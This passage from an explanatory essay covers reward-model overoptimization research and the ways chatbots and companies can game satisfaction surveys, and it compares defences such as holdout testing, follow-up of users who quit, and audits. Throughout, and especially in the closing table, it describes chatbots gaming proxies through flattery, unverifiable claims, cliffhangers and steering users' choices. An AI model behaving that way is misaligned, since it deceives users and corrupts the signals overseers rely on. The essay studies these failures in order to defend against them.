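Gaming is hard to measure because researchers rarely know the true quality of every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then selected or trained for answers that the small models scored highly, and scored those answers with the large model. The scores from the small models kept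 rising, but those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

When the team generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the true score followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the model would normally give, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the predictor. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality is highest at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$, the answers are no better than without selection, though the predictor still gives them very high scores.

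Part of the reason is that an answer can get a high predicted score because it is good or because an error raised its score. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any rise in the predicted score reflects better answers. That alone would slow progress without making the answers worse. Because quality eventually falls, Gao and colleagues infer that the errors must also behave in other ways, for example by becoming larger for unusual answers.

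More data helps, but less and less. Gao and colleagues found that predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of data, and tested their answer with a much larger stand-in for people, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Roughly,

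$$\text{best possible improvement} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point, on a standard scale equal to $d^2$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further training can't bring any more real improvement and risks making the answers worse.

By this formula, increasing the data from 50,000 comparisons to a million raises the best possible improvement by only about 13%. A company with few survey answers therefore loses fairly little, provided it stops training earlier, but sending out many more surveys would give it little extra protection. This comparison probably makes surveys look better than they are, because each label in the experiment compared two answers to one prompt, while a survey answer covers a whole month.

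*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that chatbots that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate predictor, have the same problem and follow a similar curve. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that developers can reduce over-optimization by training several predictors or by using deliberately pessimistic scores. For example, if three predictors score a reply 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the developer can use 0.3. This helps when one predictor makes an unusual error, but not when all three have learned from users whom the chatbot misled in the same way.

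These experiments treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so they measured only how inaccurate a predictor of raters' opinions can be. A company that trains on predicted survey answers also has to consider whether users' actual answers are right.

### How a company can improve its own results

A company can raise a survey score without changing its chatbot, by choosing a different question, date or group of respondents. It can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because staff prefer measures that show their work succeeding.

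Results depend on what users are asked and when. People can enjoy a chatbot that does them no good, so "Do you enjoy using it?" will usually get more favourable answers than "Has it helped you do what you wanted to do?" Honest advice to the father who criticised his daughter looked harmful after one month and helpful after six, so a company that wanted to keep a more flattering chatbot could stop measuring after one month.

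A company could also try several questions and dates and report only the best result. This makes a false positive more likely, as does using many wellbeing questionnaires.

The choice of respondents can have the largest effect. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Eighty of them would rate it 4.0 out of 5, and the other 20 would rate it 2.0, so the average is

$$\frac{80 \times 4.0 + 20 \times 2.0}{100} = 3.6$$

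If the 20 unhappy users leave before the survey, the average among those who remain is 4.0. The chatbot then looks better because a fifth of its users are no longer counted. Altman's promise to judge Sora after six months had the same weakness, since unhappy users could leave before then.

Worse, the survey can penalise a real improvement. Suppose a second version treats the 20 unhappy users better, so they stay and rate it 3.0. Its average is 3.8, lower than the first version's 4.0, even though it is better for those 20 people and no worse for anyone else. A company that used this score to train or choose its chatbots would favour those that drive dissatisfied people away.

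People also leave because a chatbot has solved their problem. If the 20 who left would have rated it 5.0, the true average is 4.2, and the survey understates how much the chatbot helped. The company can't tell whether the survey overstates or understates the benefit without asking some of the people who left.

### Defences compared

The simplest defence is to keep the survey out of training and use it only as a test. The chatbot then isn't rewarded for learning to influence the answers, and it has no predictor of them to exploit. Some pressure remains, because the company still uses the results to choose which model to release. If ten equally good models had survey averages with a standard error of 0.05 points, the top-scoring model would typically look about 0.08 points better than it was. The company can correct this by surveying a new group of users about that model. Repeatedly adjusting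 the model until it passes would gradually turn the test into a training target. The drawback of this defence is that developers can use a test to reject a bad chatbot, but not to learn how to make a better one.

Following up with people who quit can correct the error in the 100-user example. Before users leave, a company would need their permission to contact them later, and it might have to pay them to respond. Suppose it reaches 10 of the 20 who quit and each gives a rating of 2.0. Counting each of those ratings twice, to stand for the people it didn't reach, gives an average of 3.6, which is correct only if those people felt the same way. Without any follow-up, the company could still report the possible range. The average would be 3.4 if all 20 gave the lowest score, 1, and 4.2 if they all gave the highest, 5. That range includes the second version's 3.8, so the company would know that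 its survey hadn't shown which version was better.

Using several signals makes gaming harder when the signals have different weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues would train for support, truthfulness and users' ability to make their own decisions as separate targets, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. Limits protect users better than a single weighted average. Suppose a new version raises satisfaction by 0.30 SD but lowers contact with friends by 0.10 SD. With equal weights, the average would still improve, but a company that allowed at most a 0.05 SD loss of contact would reject the new version. If every signal comes from the user, however, a chatbot that distorts the user's judgment could raise them all together. At least one signal should therefore come from another source, such as an expert or a record of what happened.

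An outside auditor is the best protection against gaming by the company. The auditor could register the question and date in advance, choose a random sample of everyone who started using the chatbot, and contact those who left. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to publish regular reports on whether each update made a model more or less inclined to agree with people. To look for the kind of targeting seen in Williams and colleagues' experiment, an auditor would need access to prompts like those the company used in training. But an audit can only confirm that the company asked the right people the right question, and can't prevent the chatbot from having influenced their answers.

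A company introducing delayed surveys now could remove the most obvious incentives to game them, without any new technology, by keeping the answers out of training and following up with people who leave. Training on the answers would need more safeguards, because the chatbot, the predictor and the company could each raise the score without helping users. The table lists the main risks for each signal.

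| Signal | What the chatbot can influence before the score | How the chatbot or company could game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | The user's impression of one conversation | Flattery, or claims the user can't check | Verify the claims |
| Return visits | Habit, attachment and unfinished business | Cliffhangers, or counting visits that a notification prompted | Ask people who left, and study users during a break |
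| Delayed survey | Weeks of beliefs, standards and attachment | Explaining away bad results, or surveying only those who stayed | Ask about concrete facts, and follow up people who quit |
| Reported wellbeing | The same, though the rest of life matters more | Lowering users' standards, or reporting only the best questionnaire and date | Fix the measure and date in advance |
| Predicted survey answer | Every feature of the reply that the predictor reads | Replies that the predictor overrates | Compare with new survey answers, and stop training early |
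| Simulated outcome | The simulated user's choices, and the facts too if the simulator reads the replies | Steering users towards choices that the simulator overrates | Keep the replies out of the simulator, and compare it with real outcomes |
| Expert judgment | The text the expert reads | Replies that only sound wise, or a panel of lenient experts | Have outsiders choose the experts, and compare their judgments with outcomes |
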